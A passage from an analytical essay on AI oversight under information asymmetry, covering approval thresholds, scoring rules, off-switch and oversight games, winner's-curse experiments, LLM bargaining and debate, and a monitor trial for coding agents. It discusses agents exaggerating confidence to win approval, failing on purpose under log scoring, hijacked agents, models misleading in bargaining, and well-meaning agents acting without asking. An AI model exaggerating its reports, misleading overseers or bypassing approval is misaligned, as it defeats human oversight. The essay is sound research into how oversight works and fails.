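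### What the overseer has to know

The overseer needs to know γ and β, which depend on how developers trained the agent. A moderate error in γ/β is tolerable in the example. If γ/β is really 0.16, a threshold of 0.7 admits every agent above 0.3 and loses 3% of the possible gain. The overseer also needs to know which scoring rule applies to the agent. Under the log score, with the same break-even probability and γ/β, the reserve report would be about 0.61.

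Agents may also differ in how much they want approval. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out that there may then be no single threshold that sorts them all correctly. Suppose γ/β is 0.04 for half of the agents and 0.16 for the other half. At a threshold of 0.7, the less eager agents get approval only if their chance is above 0.5, while the more eager ones get it above 0.3. The margin now blocks useful work by the agents least inclined to exaggerate. Agents that an attacker has taken over may be the most eager of all.

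### Keeping to the threshold

As with the fast patches, the overseer must commit to its threshold in advance. In the example, commands reported at 0.7 have an average chance of 0.55, well above break-even, so an agent that reports 0.65 could argue that its command is worth accepting too. If the overseer accepts whenever the average command at a given report at least breaks even, the threshold can fall to 0.55. Agents with chances from 0.25 to 0.55 then all report 0.55, and their average chance is 0.4, so the overseer gains nothing by accepting their commands. Compared with keeping the threshold at 0.7, the overseer loses 6% of the possible gain.

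An overseer might prefer a rule under which the probability of approval rises gradually with reported confidence, rather than a sharp threshold. Suppose this probability rises linearly from zero at 0.4 to one at 0.7. An agent whose true confidence is 0.35, which the overseer should reject, now does best to report 0.5 and gets approval a third of the time. An agent whose true confidence is 0.45, which the overseer should accept, reports 0.6 and gets approval only two thirds of the time.

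Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a gradual rule can sort agents perfectly, but only if it is steep enough. In the example, it works if the chance of approval rises from zero at 0.55 to one at 0.7. A rule slightly less steep than required does little harm, because the loss shrinks with the cube of the shortfall. The shortfall affects few agents, whose chances of approval are only slightly wrong and whose commands are close to break-even.

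They also prove that a rule cannot sort agents perfectly if the chance of approval rises at a constant rate over the whole range of reports. Any rule that sorts them perfectly gives some agents a reason to exaggerate. An overseer that uses reports to decide as well as possible therefore makes those reports less accurate.

### Scoring commands that never run

The model assumes that every report gets a score, but rejected commands normally never run. If only approved commands are scored, an agent can avoid the penalty by being rejected. In the example, an honest agent with a chance of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21β if the overseer approves its command, but approval is worth only 0.09β to it, so it would rather report a lower number and be rejected. Only agents with chances above 0.9 would still want approval, and the overseer would lose about 69% of the possible gain.

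If developers have a realistic copy of the project, they could run rejected commands on it to observe the missing outcomes. Otherwise, they would have to change the incentives, for example by adding a fixed reward for each approved command to offset the expected penalty.

### Why high stakes are a problem

Reported confidence cannot exceed 1, so the margin cannot exceed 1 minus the break-even probability. Under the Brier score, the scheme therefore works only if γ/β is at most (1 − break-even probability)². This limit is 0.36 when the break-even probability is 0.4, but only 0.0004 for the branch deletion, where the break-even probability is 0.98. The agent there would have to lose at least 2,500 times as much from being certain and wrong as it gains from approval.

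If γ/β were 0.09 instead, even a threshold of 1 would admit every agent with a chance above 0.7. With V = 1 and L = 50, the overseer loses 14.3 on average from a command with a chance of 0.7.

The overseer could make approval less valuable by accepting only a random fraction of the commands reported with confidence 1. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate the fraction at which agents below break-even stop exaggerating, and prove that accepting this fraction is the best rule among those that accept nothing below break-even. In this case the fraction is about 0.4%. The overseer would accept no bad bets but would lose more than 99% of the useful work.

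The log score does not have this limit, because its penalty grows without bound as a report approaches 1. With a break-even probability of 0.98 and γ/β at 0.09, the reserve report is about 0.99992. An agent with a 1 in 50 chance of failure could get approval by claiming a 1 in 12,000 chance. If γ/β were 1, the reserve report would have more than twenty nines after the decimal point. This still works mathematically, but an overseer could hardly base decisions on such small differences in a language model's reports.

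The log score can also give an agent a reason to fail on purpose. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows this for models that choose both an answer and a confidence. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the log penalty on its reported confidence. An answer with an even chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer, reported with zero confidence, earns 0. Under the Brier score, the uncertain answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0, so the model has no reason to give a wrong answer on purpose.

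### Do language models face such a score?

Most training doesn't penalise inaccurate confidence. Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning used a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model is sure of. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that we should expect models trained this way to be overconfident. Lovén and colleagues find that the standard methods for training models on human preferences don't use a proper score either, and there the raters' liking for confident answers can make exaggeration worse. For a model that gains from approval but faces no accuracy penalty, β is zero, there is no reserve report, and the model's reports to the overseer are again cheap talk.

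Developers can add the penalty during training. Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. On questions that required combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it. On types of questions the model hadn't trained on, the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46. *ConfTuner* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) also use the Brier score to train models to state their confidence.

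In Damani and colleagues' experiments, however, the model gained nothing from sounding confident, so γ was zero. The experiments show that a model can learn to report its confidence more accurately when only accuracy is rewarded, but they don't test whether a threshold can correct for exaggeration when approval is rewarded too. Under their reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, a threshold could do this at a break-even probability of 0.98 only if approval were worth no more than 0.0004. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and the agent needs approval to finish them, approval would probably be worth far more than that.

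### The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma

Lovén and colleagues prove that if some of the most useful actions have chances of success below the overseer's threshold, an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly and get approval. It has to accept some rejections, exaggerate its confidence, or propose a safer but less useful action that clears the threshold honestly.

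The claim that the right margin sacrifices no useful work is weaker if agents can switch to a safer action. The reserve report sorts agents perfectly if each one always proposes its most useful action, but Lovén and colleagues' theorem does not cover agents that switch. Suppose that in the earlier example an agent has a useful command with a chance of 0.5. Reporting 0.7 brings a penalty of 0.04β and leaves the agent with a gain of 0.05β. If it also has a routine command that clears the threshold with an honest report and brings a gain of 0.06β when approved, it will propose that one, and the overseer will never see the useful command.

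The researchers also tested the effect of optimising for both accuracy and approval. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 100 questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and coding, up to 32 times each. A selection rule then picked the answer with the best total of Brier score and a bonus for clearing the threshold. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words.

With no bonus, choosing from 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking the first answer. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as accuracy, the penalty was 41% higher than with no bonus. On questions where the model's usual success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the selected reports fell between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. The theory predicts this bunching. Two other models gave similar results. But the researchers wrote the bonus into the selection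 rule, which also used the correctness of each answer. The experiment therefore shows what optimising this payoff produces, but not whether an agent trained in the ordinary way would pursue it.

Overseers will find it hard to catch exaggeration by checking outcomes, because halving the exaggeration quadruples the number of outcomes needed. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, Lovén and colleagues' formula gives about 67 outcomes to detect an exaggeration of 0.3 and about 15,000 to detect one of 0.02. Detection is easier when agents claim to be certain, because a single failure then disproves the claim.

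Developers could instead have a separate model, a critic, report the confidence, and reward it only for accuracy. The critic would gain nothing from approval, so its γ would be zero, and the overseer could set the threshold at the break-even probability with no margin, however high the stakes. This requires the critic to know what the agent knows about the command. If the critic's estimates are noisy, some bad commands will get through, roughly in proportion to the noise. For example, if the break-even probability is 0.98, an overestimate of two percentage points would let through a command with a 97% chance of being good.

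## When the better informed agent shares the overseer's goals

Submission fees and reserve reports protect the overseer from an agent that gains when bad proposals pass. An agent that wants exactly what the overseer wants doesn't gain from bad proposals, so its extra knowledge is a reason to accept more of what it proposes. Several models of AI oversight assume shared goals, and in these models a wider margin mostly makes the overseer reject useful work.

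### Waiting for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is. The paper proves that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off, because the person lets good actions through and stops bad ones. In the branch-deletion example, where V is 1, L is 50 and 99% of commands are good, acting at once is worth 0.49 on average, while waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 0.99.

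The advantage of waiting shrinks as the overseer makes more mistakes. If the overseer stopped every bad command but also rejected more than about half of the good ones, waiting would be worth less than 0.49, and an agent that shared its goals would do better to act without asking. Too wide a margin can therefore give even a well-meaning agent a reason to bypass the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent also has less reason to wait if it is overconfident about its goals, or if it could disable the switch, get the same information elsewhere and then decide.

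### Two partial views of one decision

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see something the other can't. In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). The four combinations are equally likely. If the code runs, the user and agent both get the payoff below. If it doesn't, both get 0.

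| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks and tells the user nothing else. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user should refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so the user should accept. Averaged over both versions, it is worth +1.

Suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the user keeps to the same rule. Legacy code is worth 1 on average, and modern code is worth 2.5 because the user refuses it on version 1.0 and accepts it on version 2.0. The overall average rises to 1.75, which Garber and colleagues show is the best the pair can do without further communication. If the agent never asked, the average would be only 0.5.

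The whole improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0. Running that code is worth 3, but a user who can't tell it from the modern code that crashes the computer would refuse it. The agent prevents this false rejection by running the code without asking.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the whole decision alone without any loss, even if neither side knows everything. An agent that shares the overseer's goals and knows everything relevant that the overseer knows therefore needs no approval, and rejecting its proposal can't improve the outcome. The overseer's approval is useful only if the overseer knows something relevant that the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague is still working on one of the branches.

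If the agent's request also tells the user which kind of code it has, the user can accept exactly the two good combinations, and the average payoff rises to 2. When goals are shared, an overseer that knows too little should therefore ask for an explanation before it considers a wider margin. More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the agent ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message turns an agent that always asks into one that almost never does.

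### Fewer requests, better decisions

Giving the overseer more information can also make the agent ask less. Another version of the example has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask. The user refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and accepts on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the user can see the whole number, the best average payoff is 4/3, but the agent must run type A code without asking to reach it. A user who recognises version 1.1 would accept, so asking about type A code would no longer prevent its failure on that version. Asking would still lose the gain of 1 on version 1.0, where the user refuses.

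The number of requests is thus a poor measure of how well oversight works. In this example, better information raises the average payoff even if the user ignores what a request implies. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some other cases, giving such a user more information lowers it.

### A request as a warning

In Tong's warehouse example, only the robot knows whether the shelf is sound. A retrieval gains 430 if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it isn't. The probability that it is sound is 0.70, so accepting gains 49 on average. The break-even probability is 0.66, so a rejection margin of just 0.04 would block every retrieval.

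Under Tong's remedy, the robot asks for review only when it detects a hazard, and the operator then stops the retrieval. With the penalty of 100 for asking, the average becomes 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271.

| Operator's rule | Average result |
|---|---|
| Accept every retrieval | +49 |
| Reject every retrieval, with no requests | 0 |
| Stop only the retrievals the robot asks about | +271 |

Tong's own estimate of the improvement is 96 rather than 222, because the robot in the model is also unsure what the operator wants. There is a 50% chance that the operator wouldn't want to stop even a hazardous retrieval, in which case the request is wasted. The average gain is therefore 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would object to a hazardous retrieval is above 100/840, or about 0.12.

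That limit doesn't depend on how common hazards are, because the robot asks only when it has found one. If hazards became rarer, the robot would ask less often. But an operator who treats a request as routine will approve it, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

A request is a useful warning only if it is selective. If the robot also asked about a fraction f of the sound retrievals, and the operator stopped those too, the average would be 271 − 371f. That is better than accepting everything only if f is below about 60%. For a coding tool that must ask before every command, f is 100%. Its requests don't show which commands the agent considers risky, so the user has to find out some other way.

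An operator who starts out ignoring requests may learn to heed them. In the example, 90% of hazardous retrievals end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, which never happens on a sound shelf. If the same hazard persists, the operator discovers it after 1.1 retrievals on average, at an average loss of 840 each. Tong shows that the robot can benefit from sending a request it expects the operator to ignore, because the operator will then take later requests seriously. Learning from outcomes takes much longer if good and bad proposals lead to similar results, because the number of proposals needed is roughly inversely proportional to how much information each outcome provides on average.

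The operator in Tong's model can't stop a robot that doesn't ask. Safety therefore depends on the robot's willingness to raise the alarm.

### Training agents to ask selectively

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how an agent might learn when to ask. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. Their main theorem is that if switching from asking to acting at some step doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either.

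The theorem assumes that the interaction is a Markov potential game, meaning that whenever either player alone changes its behaviour, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as a single quantity shared by both players. It also assumes that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, but the theorem then follows almost by definition. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as specifications for designers to meet, rather than as facts about existing agents.

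The researchers tested the idea on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a payment service and the user's instructions leave out something important. One language model played the agent and another played the human. They were trained separately on a shared reward that penalised harm, asking and overseeing. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, so a request was a very good sign that a step was risky. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

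The researchers decided in advance which steps were risky and built the harm into the reward. Their result is good evidence that, when designers can specify what counts as harm, agents can learn to ask selectively. They didn't test an agent that had acquired some other goal, or use a real person as overseer.

Overman and Bayati also derive a weaker guarantee for when the goals differ. If the agent's total value and the human's never differ by more than δ, the human is sure to benefit from the agent acting alone only when the agent prefers acting alone by more than 2δ. The size of this safety margin depends on how far the goals diverge, not on how much more the agent knows. The margin is hard to apply because an agent with its own goals may exaggerate how strongly it prefers to act.

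Small differences in reward can also add up over many steps. If each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, the limit is 40. In one of the paper's experiments, the penalty for a safety violation was 50, so this guarantee would permit a loss almost as large as that penalty.

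### How sure the overseer needs to be

The overseer can't observe an agent's goals directly. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that someone willing to hand over every possible decision must expect near-perfect agreement with the agent's goals and must defer to its judgement. But handing over one kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement.

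In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob has learned one value that is not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But suppose Bob's payoff from opening the box is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's. He then opens some boxes that Alice would want left shut and leaves shut some that she would want opened. This lowers her average to 1.92, so Alice should decide for herself, even though Bob knows just as much as before. If Bob's payoff differed from hers by anything between −1.5 and +1, he would make the same choices as if their goals were identical.

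Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that is either entirely helpful or intent on harm. It advises a designer on which patients to treat, and a correct treatment gains as much as a wrong one loses. If the probability that the AI is harmful is above one half, the designer should give it no influence. As that probability falls, the designer should give it more influence, and an intermediate level may be best for patient groups in which close to half need treatment.

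The designer controls the risk by limiting how many cases the AI can affect. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will tolerate wrong treatment of at most 10% of patients. The designer can then give the AI only information that singles out a tenth of the patients. An overseer of coding agents could similarly restrict an unproven agent to a few projects instead of judging all of its commands more strictly.

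When the stakes are unequal and few patients need treatment, the same reasoning gives V/(V + L) instead of one half. At V = 1 and L = 50 this is 1.96%, so the designer would have to be more than 98% sure that the AI was helpful, which is the same break-even probability as before.

An overseer with a monitor can adjust more gradually. Suppose the monitor rates how likely each command is to be good, without accounting for how agents choose what to submit. If agents are k times as likely to submit a command when it is bad as when it is good, the overseer should accept commands rated above kL/(V + kL). When k is 1, this threshold equals the break-even probability of 0.980, and the rejection margin is zero.

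Now suppose that every agent knows which commands are bad. Agents that share the overseer's goals withhold 90% of them, so their k is 0.1. The others have a higher k. If the overseer's confidence in shared goals is s, and both kinds submit good commands equally often, the overall k is 0.1s plus (1 − s) times the k of the others. The table compares mildly careless agents, with a k of 3, and agents that an attacker has taken over, with a k of 100. About half of the commands that the taken-over agents submit are bad. The figures for false rejections are based on the suspicion scores used earlier, with d = 2 and 1% of potential commands bad.

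| Confidence in shared goals | Rating needed if the others are careless | Good commands rejected | Rating needed if the others are hijacked | Good commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.833 | 0.6% | 0.833 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.837 | 0.7% | 0.909 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.866 | 0.9% | 0.982 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.951 | 3.5% | 0.998 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.987 | 13% | 0.9996 | 73% |
| 0% | 0.993 | 21% | 0.9998 | 83% |

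The margin should turn positive when confidence in shared goals falls below 69% if the alternative is a careless agent, or below 99.1% if it is a hijacked one. At 90% confidence, the overseer rejects 3.5% of good commands when the alternative is careless and 43% when it is hijacked. The losses would be larger if hijacked agents also disguised their bad commands, because the scores would then be less informative.

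The overseer's trust in an agent's silence also depends on shared goals. Suppose the warehouse operator can also block retrievals that the robot doesn't ask about. If the robot might have no warning system, silence is mildly reassuring or at worst uninformative, and the operator should keep accepting proposals that come without a warning. If the robot might instead propose only hazardous retrievals and never warn, the operator should accept such proposals only while more than about 74% sure that the robot shares the operator's goals. This is well below the roughly 98% needed for branch deletions, because a warehouse accident loses about twice what a good retrieval gains, while a bad deletion loses 50 times what a good one gains.

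Checking an agent's work can raise the overseer's confidence quickly if a hijacked agent behaves badly from the start. If half of a hijacked agent's commands are bad, each good command the overseer checks roughly doubles the odds that the agent shares the overseer's goals. Four good commands in a row would raise the overseer's confidence from 90% to above 99.1%. But an agent that behaves well until it finds something worth attacking would pass the same checks. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by trial and error which agents to trust, but add that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

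## Experiments with people and models as the less informed judge

The calculations so far assume that the overseer works out what an agent's decision to submit a proposal implies about that proposal. In experiments, most people don't make this kind of inference, even when they have money at stake and know the other side is better informed.

### Acquiring a company

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, studied a buyer who can make one offer for a company. The company's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share, depending on the result of an oil exploration project. The owner will know the result before answering, but the buyer must make the offer without knowing it. The company is always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the owner. The owner accepts any offer equal to or above the company's value to the owner.

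As in Akerlof's used-car market, a successful offer of b buys a company worth only 0.75b to the buyer on average. A successful offer of 60, for example, buys a company worth 45 on average, so the buyer loses 15. Every offer above zero therefore loses money on average, and the buyer's best offer is zero.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that more than 90% of participants made a positive offer for the company and that a majority offered between 50 and 75. Results were similar whether or not they played for money. Participants typically reasoned that the company was worth 50 on average to its owner and 75 to them, so any price in between would suit both sides. That would be right if the owner knew no more than the buyer. An overseer makes the same mistake if it knows that 99% of possible commands are good and ignores how the agent chose which ones to submit.

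Economists call this mistake the winner's curse, after a problem that three oil engineers described in 1971. When several companies bid for the right to drill, each relies on its own estimate of the amount of oil. The company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated. In a classroom version, students bid for jars of coins and other objects worth $8. Their estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. The same effect can mislead an overseer when an agent drafts many versions of a command and submits the one that the monitor rates safest, because this favours versions whose danger the monitor has underestimated.

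People also respond to stronger selection in the wrong direction. Winning an auction against more rivals is stronger evidence that the winner overestimated the item's value, so bidders should become more cautious as the number of rivals grows. Thaler describes experiments by Kagel and Levin in which groups of three to five bidders earned about 65% of what ideal bidders would have earned. Groups of six or seven bid more aggressively and lost $0.88 per auction, whereas ideal bidders would have gained $4.68.

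Practice helps very little. In another experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students played the company game 20 times for money and saw the company's true value after every round. Five of them learned to offer a dollar or less, after eight rounds on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly towards the end.

Professional experience doesn't necessarily help either. Construction managers, who bid against competitors for a living, did no better than students in a laboratory auction. The researchers suspected that the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their trade but didn't transfer to a new setting. Similarly, a programmer who is good at reviewing colleagues' code may be a novice at judging what an AI agent chooses to submit.

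Evidence from real auctions is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies made money, but that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more by bidding less.

### Why people offer too much

Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested two explanations. One is that buyers misjudge what the owner knows or how the owner will behave. The other is that buyers have trouble reasoning from something that hasn't happened yet, such as "if my offer succeeds, this is probably one of the cheaper companies".

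To separate the two, Charness and Levin removed the owner. Participants chose a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards with values from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the card's value. The odds were almost the same as in the company game, but participants had no other person's knowledge or motives to misjudge. Average bids still ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks, and people bid zero only 8% to 40% of the time.

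Some participants might have bid only because bidding nothing is boring. Charness and Levin therefore ran a version with cards from 20 to 119, where the best bid, 40, makes a profit on average. People bid 63 to 68 on average, and 83% to 88% of their bids were too high.

A simpler version had only two card values, 0 and 99, in equal numbers. The only sensible bids are 0, which is safe, and 99, which gains 49.5 or loses 99 with equal chance. People bid zero 30% to 59% of the time. Charness and Levin also described the possible bids to other participants as gambles, with the gains, losses and probabilities written out. Of these participants, 85% chose the gamble equivalent to bidding zero. People took the bad gamble more often when they had to work out its payoffs and probabilities from a rule about which bids succeed.

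The comparison is imperfect because the people choosing gambles decided once and the bidders decided 30 times. Bids in the card game were also lower than in most studies with an owner, so misjudging another person may add to the problem. But people still make the mistake when no other person is involved, so reminding overseers that agents know more or may have their own motives is unlikely to be enough.

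More detailed instructions with worked examples raised the share of zero bids in the 100-card game by 18 to 19 percentage points. An overseer would probably benefit more from seeing the finished calculation, such as "3% of the commands like this one that agents submit do damage", than from a general figure it has to adjust itself. You et al. found something similar in language models, which scored better when a simple rule compared the options for them.

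The card game also shows why people learn so little from experience. About a third of successful bids make a profit, so a bad strategy often appears to work. After a bid that bought nothing, 30% of people raised their next bid and 14% lowered it, perhaps because they wanted something to happen. After a loss, 20% raised their bid and 55% lowered it. Over 30 rounds, these reactions roughly cancelled out and bids hardly changed.

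### When the same mistake makes buyers too cautious

Ignoring selection doesn't always lead people to offer too much. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which the company's value to its owner is spread evenly between X and X + R. The best offer and the naive offer can be compared in four steps:

1. An offer of b buys every company worth between X and b to its owner, which is a fraction (b − X)/R of them.
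2. A buyer who allows for selection knows that these companies are worth 1.5 × (X + b)/2 on average. The most profitable offer is then 2X, or X + R if that is lower.
3. A buyer who ignores selection expects any company to be worth 1.5 × (X + R/2). The offer that looks most profitable is then 1.25X + 0.375R.
4. The naive offer is therefore too high when R is more than 2X, and too low when R is less than 2X, as long as R is large enough for the best offer to be 2X.

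| Company's value to its owner | Best offer | Offer that ignores selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

In the last row, the best offer buys every company, while the naive buyer gets only about 62% of them and misses the most valuable ones. The naive buyer overlooks that a higher offer would also persuade owners of better companies to sell, and sees it only as paying more for the same average company.

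On average, participants offered more than the naive calculation's 3.56 in the first design and less than its 0.81 in the last. Advice to be more careful would have helped them in the first design but hurt them in the last. An overseer could repeat the mistake from the last design if it tightens its threshold and assumes the mix of proposals will stay the same, because honest agents may be the first to stop submitting.

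### Language models as bidders and bargainers

Language models also have trouble with auctions in which winning suggests that the bidder overestimated the item's value. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model bid against each other. In some auctions, each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. In others, the item had the same value for every bidder, between 20 and 29, and each bidder saw an estimate that could be up to 20 too high or too low. A bidder who sees a high estimate in the second kind of auction should suspect that the estimate is too high, especially if its bid would win.

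The contrast is clearest for GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering. When it knew its own value and the winner paid the winning bid, its bids differed from the theoretical optimum by an average of 0.08%. When it had only an estimate, they differed by 30%, compared with 54% to 60% for the other four models. Shah and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of auction on one scale, so the size of the increase is only a rough guide. But GPT-5-mini clearly had no trouble with the rules or arithmetic of ordinary bidding.

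In a separate test, Shah and colleagues showed bidders the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning, much as with the business students. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. A current model might well solve the auction when asked to bid in it. But these auctions don't address the harder question of whether it would make the same inference unprompted while reviewing hundreds of commands.

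Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested newer models on haggling over goods such as a bag of rice. A buyer and a seller exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. Each had a private price limit, and in some trials only one side knew the other's. Theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gains from the deal.

The uninformed side took most of the gains. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, an uninformed buyer got 70% of them and an uninformed seller 68%. The four other models showed the same pattern. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed side opened with an offer beyond the other side's true limit, which it couldn't see. The informed side opened more gently and conceded more, though it did try to mislead. When another model rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true, informed bargainers averaged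 between 1.0 and 1.3. Uninformed bargainers got the better deal even though they were somewhat trusting.

A better informed model that is willing to mislead doesn't automatically profit from its advantage, but training can change this. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own profit, it struck better deals and became less honest.

A tough opening offer risked little in this game because both sides knew what the goods were worth to them, every deal was worth making, and at least 97% of trials ended in one. An overseer can't haggle over a command, and the command may hide a loss many times larger than its benefit. The game therefore doesn't show that an uninformed overseer can protect itself by being tough.

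Some newer simulations hide quality instead of price limits. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 plays both customers and experts in a market for services such as repairs, where customers can't diagnose their own problems. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a used-goods market where buyers rate sellers after each purchase, but one deceiver controls several seller identities, each with its own reputation. If buyers stop trusting one, the deceiver can keep selling through the others. An overseer that relies on an agent's track record has the same weakness unless it can recognise the agent from one session to the next.

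### Judging arguments from a better informed model

AI safety researchers have mostly studied a different version of the problem, in which a judge chooses an answer after hearing from one or two experts who have read a text the judge hasn't. In consultancy, one expert argues for a single answer, which may be wrong. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used people as both experts and judges. Judges chose the right answer 74% of the time after consultancy and 84% after debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the experts. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

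In consultancy, the expert argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so an accuracy of 74% means that the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to 52%. If the two rates were equal, judges would accept 26% of the wrong answers, and 26% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. An overseer with V = 1 and L = 50 can tolerate only about 2% wrong answers among those it accepts, so such a judge would be useless to it. But if only 1% of proposals were bad, a judge with the same error rates would be fairly useful. Only about 0.4% of the accepted proposals would be bad, and the net gain per 10,000 proposals would be about 6,030, compared with 4,900 from accepting everything.

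These experiments measure how well judges resist persuasion. They don't test whether judges allow for selection, because the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, so its support for that answer was no evidence either way. Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose their own side in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Judges were then convinced by wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. A consultant that usually picks the answer it believes creates favourable selection, so a judge can reasonably trust it more than one assigned an answer. The risk is then concentrated in cases where the consultant is mistaken or wants to mislead.

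Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the experts' sides were assigned at random. Debate also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but this comparison gave mixed results on other tasks. The benefit seems to come largely from a second informed party with a reason to reveal what the first left out. For the branch deletion, the second party could be another model that has read the same project and argues against the command.

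Judges in the debate experiments have to pick one of two answers, so those experiments can't show how much useful work a suspicious judge would refuse. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the overseers turned down many correct recommendations, which suggests that the amount could be large.

### A trial with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with an automated monitor on the task that overseers of coding agents face. An outside research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers approved or rejected an agent's commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine requests, but it never ran, even if the tester approved it.

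The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the monitor, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how much the commands stopped by each overlapped.

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the monitor would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the monitor blocked but just 5% of those it missed. A second overseer adds less than its own catch rate suggests if it tends to miss the same things as the first.

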